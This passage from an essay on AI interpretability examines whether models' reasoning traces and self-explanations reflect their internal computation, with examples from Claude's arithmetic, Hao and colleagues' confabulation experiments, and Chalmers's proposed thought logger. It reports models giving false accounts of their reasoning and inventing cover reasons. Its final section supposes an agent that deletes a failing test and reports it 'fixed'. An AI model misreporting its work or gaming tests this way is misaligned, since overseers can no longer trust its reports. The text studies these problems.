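That explanation wouldn't work for long chains of dependent steps, where the network has to write down its results to reuse them. The maze networks also wrote out the path one move at a time, and this may have been all the writing they needed. When the normal network solved a maze of the first kind, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time, even though a single mistake made a trace invalid. The maze results are therefore a reason to test what traces do in each kind of problem, rather than to assume that they are always meaningless.

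### Asking a model how it got its answer

People also ask models to explain answers they have already given. An explanation written afterwards can't have helped produce the answer. It will be accurate only if the model has, or can guess, the right information about how it reached the answer.

Researchers compared such an explanation with the internal steps when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found two routes running side by side:

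- One estimated the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other found the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Claude answered 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it got this answer, Claude described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. The steps the researchers had traced did not include carrying a 1.

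The researchers also found the last-digit route in a very different task, completing a journal reference. The journal began in 1960, so to date volume 36, Claude in effect added 36 to 1959 and wrote "1995". When the researchers replaced the features for "6 plus 9" with features for "9 plus 9", it wrote "1998". This change in output confirms that the network uses the features, although the method may miss other parts of the calculation.

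Other models also have unfamiliar ways of adding. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring, and add by combining positions on it. Suppose each turn of the helix covers ten numbers. Moving 6 places around the circle and then 9 more ends at the same point as moving 5, so the position on the circle gives the last digit of the sum.

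Claude's explanation was a good justification, since anyone can use the school method to confirm that the answer is 95, but it was a false account of what Claude did. The researchers suggest that a model learns to add and to explain addition through separate processes. The question "How did you get that?" is also ambiguous, because a teacher who asks it often wants a method that works rather than a report of what the pupil was thinking.

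Sometimes a model's explanation matches its internal steps. The same researchers told Claude about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. Claude suggested disturbed vision and explained that the case looked like pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia were active before Claude named the condition. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a problem with the bile ducts.

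People also give false explanations of their own behaviour without lying, which psychologists call confabulation. Citing a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, Kambhampati and colleagues say that people explain their decisions afterwards to teach or convince a listener, and may reveal little about how they reached them. A shopper who always takes whichever shirt is on the right might say that she liked the fabric. She may be sincerely working out a sensible reason for her choice, as an onlooker would.

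The shopper has no record of what influenced her, but a model may be able to reread its trace. Hao and colleagues used this difference in a second experiment, where they put the sentence about Einstein into the trace and then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned him. Some of the inserted sentences gave an extreme reason, such as hatred of humans, and others gave a plausible one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name.

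| Model | Admitted the extreme reason | Admitted the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The models usually made up another explanation, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. One model that gave the real reason cited an instruction in its private "think" section, so at least in that case the model still had access to the inserted text.

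The true rates of admission are probably somewhat higher, because the researchers put the follow-up question to every edited run, including those where the model had listed the expected answer and had nothing to admit. If every admission came from a run where the answer was missing, DeepSeek-R1's rate would rise to about 63% for plausible reasons but still be only about 7% for extreme ones. The gap suggests that lack of access isn't the whole explanation. Post-training may have made models unlikely to attribute hateful reasons to themselves, even when those reasons are in the trace.

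An introspective report should depend on the internal state it describes. Rereading a trace isn't introspection, because anyone with the text could do it. Researchers could test for introspection with the sum by making Claude reach 95 by a different internal route, keeping the question the same, and asking again how it got there. An introspective report would change with the route, whereas an explanation from general knowledge of arithmetic would stay the same.

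Young mentions research in which models could predict whether they would answer a question correctly. This suggests that they have some information about themselves, but they might only be judging how obscure the question is, which an outsider could also do.

### Logging what a system believes and wants

Since a model's own account can be incomplete or false, researchers might try to read its reasons from its internal states instead. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes building what he calls a thought logger. This would be a separate system that takes the facts about a network's computation, and about its surroundings where they matter, and lists what the network believes and aims at as it works. A log of the diagnosis might look like this:

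- Goal: name the patient's illness.
- Judgement, credence 0.9: the letter suggests arthritis.
- Judgement, credence 0.6: the scan shows arthritis.
- Action: answer "arthritis".

Credence is degree of belief, from 0 to 1. Chalmers also suggests reason logging, which would link each entry to the earlier ones that helped produce it. The doctor needs those links because they would show whether the diagnosis came from the letter, the scan or both.

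The log has to record more than which concepts are active, because the concepts of killing and of humans could both be active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". It also has to record the system's attitude to each thought, since believing that banks often refuse loans to a certain group is very different from having that as a goal.

Chalmers wants to log the attitudes of AI systems without first settling whether they have minds. He therefore allows "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat can have if it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. He would also count map-like states, so the network need not contain anything like sentences. But the log entries must still be written in some language. Whoever writes the entry "the scan shows arthritis" assumes that the model groups illnesses roughly as we do when we use the word "arthritis".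 Chalmers allows for cases where this assumption is false and suggests that a log may need new notation for thoughts our language can't express.

No existing method comes close to a full log. Jiahai Feng and colleagues combined probes for names, probes for countries, and a test of which name the network had linked to which country. They could then read off facts such as "Greg lives in Italy", but only the kinds of facts they had chosen in advance. Edits like the one that moved the Eiffel Tower to Berlin change only some of what a network writes. After an edit that places the tower in Rome, a network still doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the log entry "believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would predict only part of its behaviour. Reasoning traces are already in sentences, but Chalmers notes that they are often inaccurate and probably leave out important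 beliefs and goals.

Credences are hard to measure too. Millière and Buckner report an objection by Keeling and Street that the probability a model gives a word isn't the same as its confidence in a thought. If a model gives "arthritis" a probability of 0.6 as the next word and "osteoarthritis" 0.3, it might be 90% confident that the patient has arthritis, because osteoarthritis is a kind of arthritis. Or the numbers might partly reflect which word doctors use more often.

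Several logs may also fit the same evidence. One might record that the model wants to be right and trusts the letter, while another might record that it wants to please the doctor and believes the letter expresses her opinion. Both predict the same diagnosis until the doctor says she disagrees with the letter. If no possible test could separate two logs, choosing between them would reflect the interpreter's preferences rather than a fact about the model.

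A log can identify the right objects and still misdescribe the thoughts about them. Suppose Ann believes that the evening star is a planet but has no view about the morning star. "Believes that Venus is a planet" would be a poor entry for her, because we couldn't use it to predict when she sets up her camera. Chalmers suggests using descriptions where an ordinary name would bring in facts from outside the system, for example "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". Similarly, "believes that the evening star is a planet" would be a better entry for Ann.

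### The model's word and the reader's concept

People who interpret traces face the same difficulty, because they have to decide what the model's words mean. DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" in which its R1 model wrote "aha" while working on a problem, as if it had suddenly realised something. Kambhampati and colleagues object that a person's "aha" marks a change in mental state, and that a model has no such state. They argue that the only change after the model writes the word is one more token in its input.

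The word "aha" in a model's written reasoning does not by itself prove that the model has realised anything, since the word is common in the text that models learn from. But something in the network's activations made "aha" likely at that point, and this could have been a state that registers a mistake. Researchers could test this by looking for a state that is active before "aha" and suppressing it. If the model then stopped correcting its mistakes, the word would have marked something like a realisation. If it still corrected them as before, "aha" was probably only a phrase learned from the training text.

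Researchers' labels can cause the same confusion. Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that it labelled "sycophancy" because it was active in cases of flattery. Chalmers points out that someone can flatter people without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may reflect a tendency in the model's behaviour rather than a concept it uses. Hao and colleagues found that directions linked to deception were strongly active when models gave false explanations. Those directions might respond to any invented statement, including fiction, so their activity doesn't show that the model represented the user as someone to deceive.

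Ordinary words are easier to misread because readers rarely question them. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a program that fails a test, and the agent writes in its trace, "The test is fixed." She takes this to mean that the program now works. But the agent may use "fixed" for any test that has stopped failing, including one it has deleted. The two uses agree in most cases, so she could read hundreds of traces without noticing the difference. She would then wrongly conclude that the agent stopped because the program worked, when it stopped because no test was failing.

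To find out which concept the agent means by "fixed", she has to look at cases where the two uses of the word give different answers. She could delete a test herself, ask the agent whether the program is fixed, and then ask whether it gives the right result. If the agent answers yes and then no, it distinguishes a program with no failing tests from one that works, and merely uses "fixed" more loosely than she does. If it answers yes to both, it may have made a mistake about this program, or it may not have her concept of a working program. She could then show it the wrong result and see whether it changes its answer, both for this program and for the next one with a missing test.
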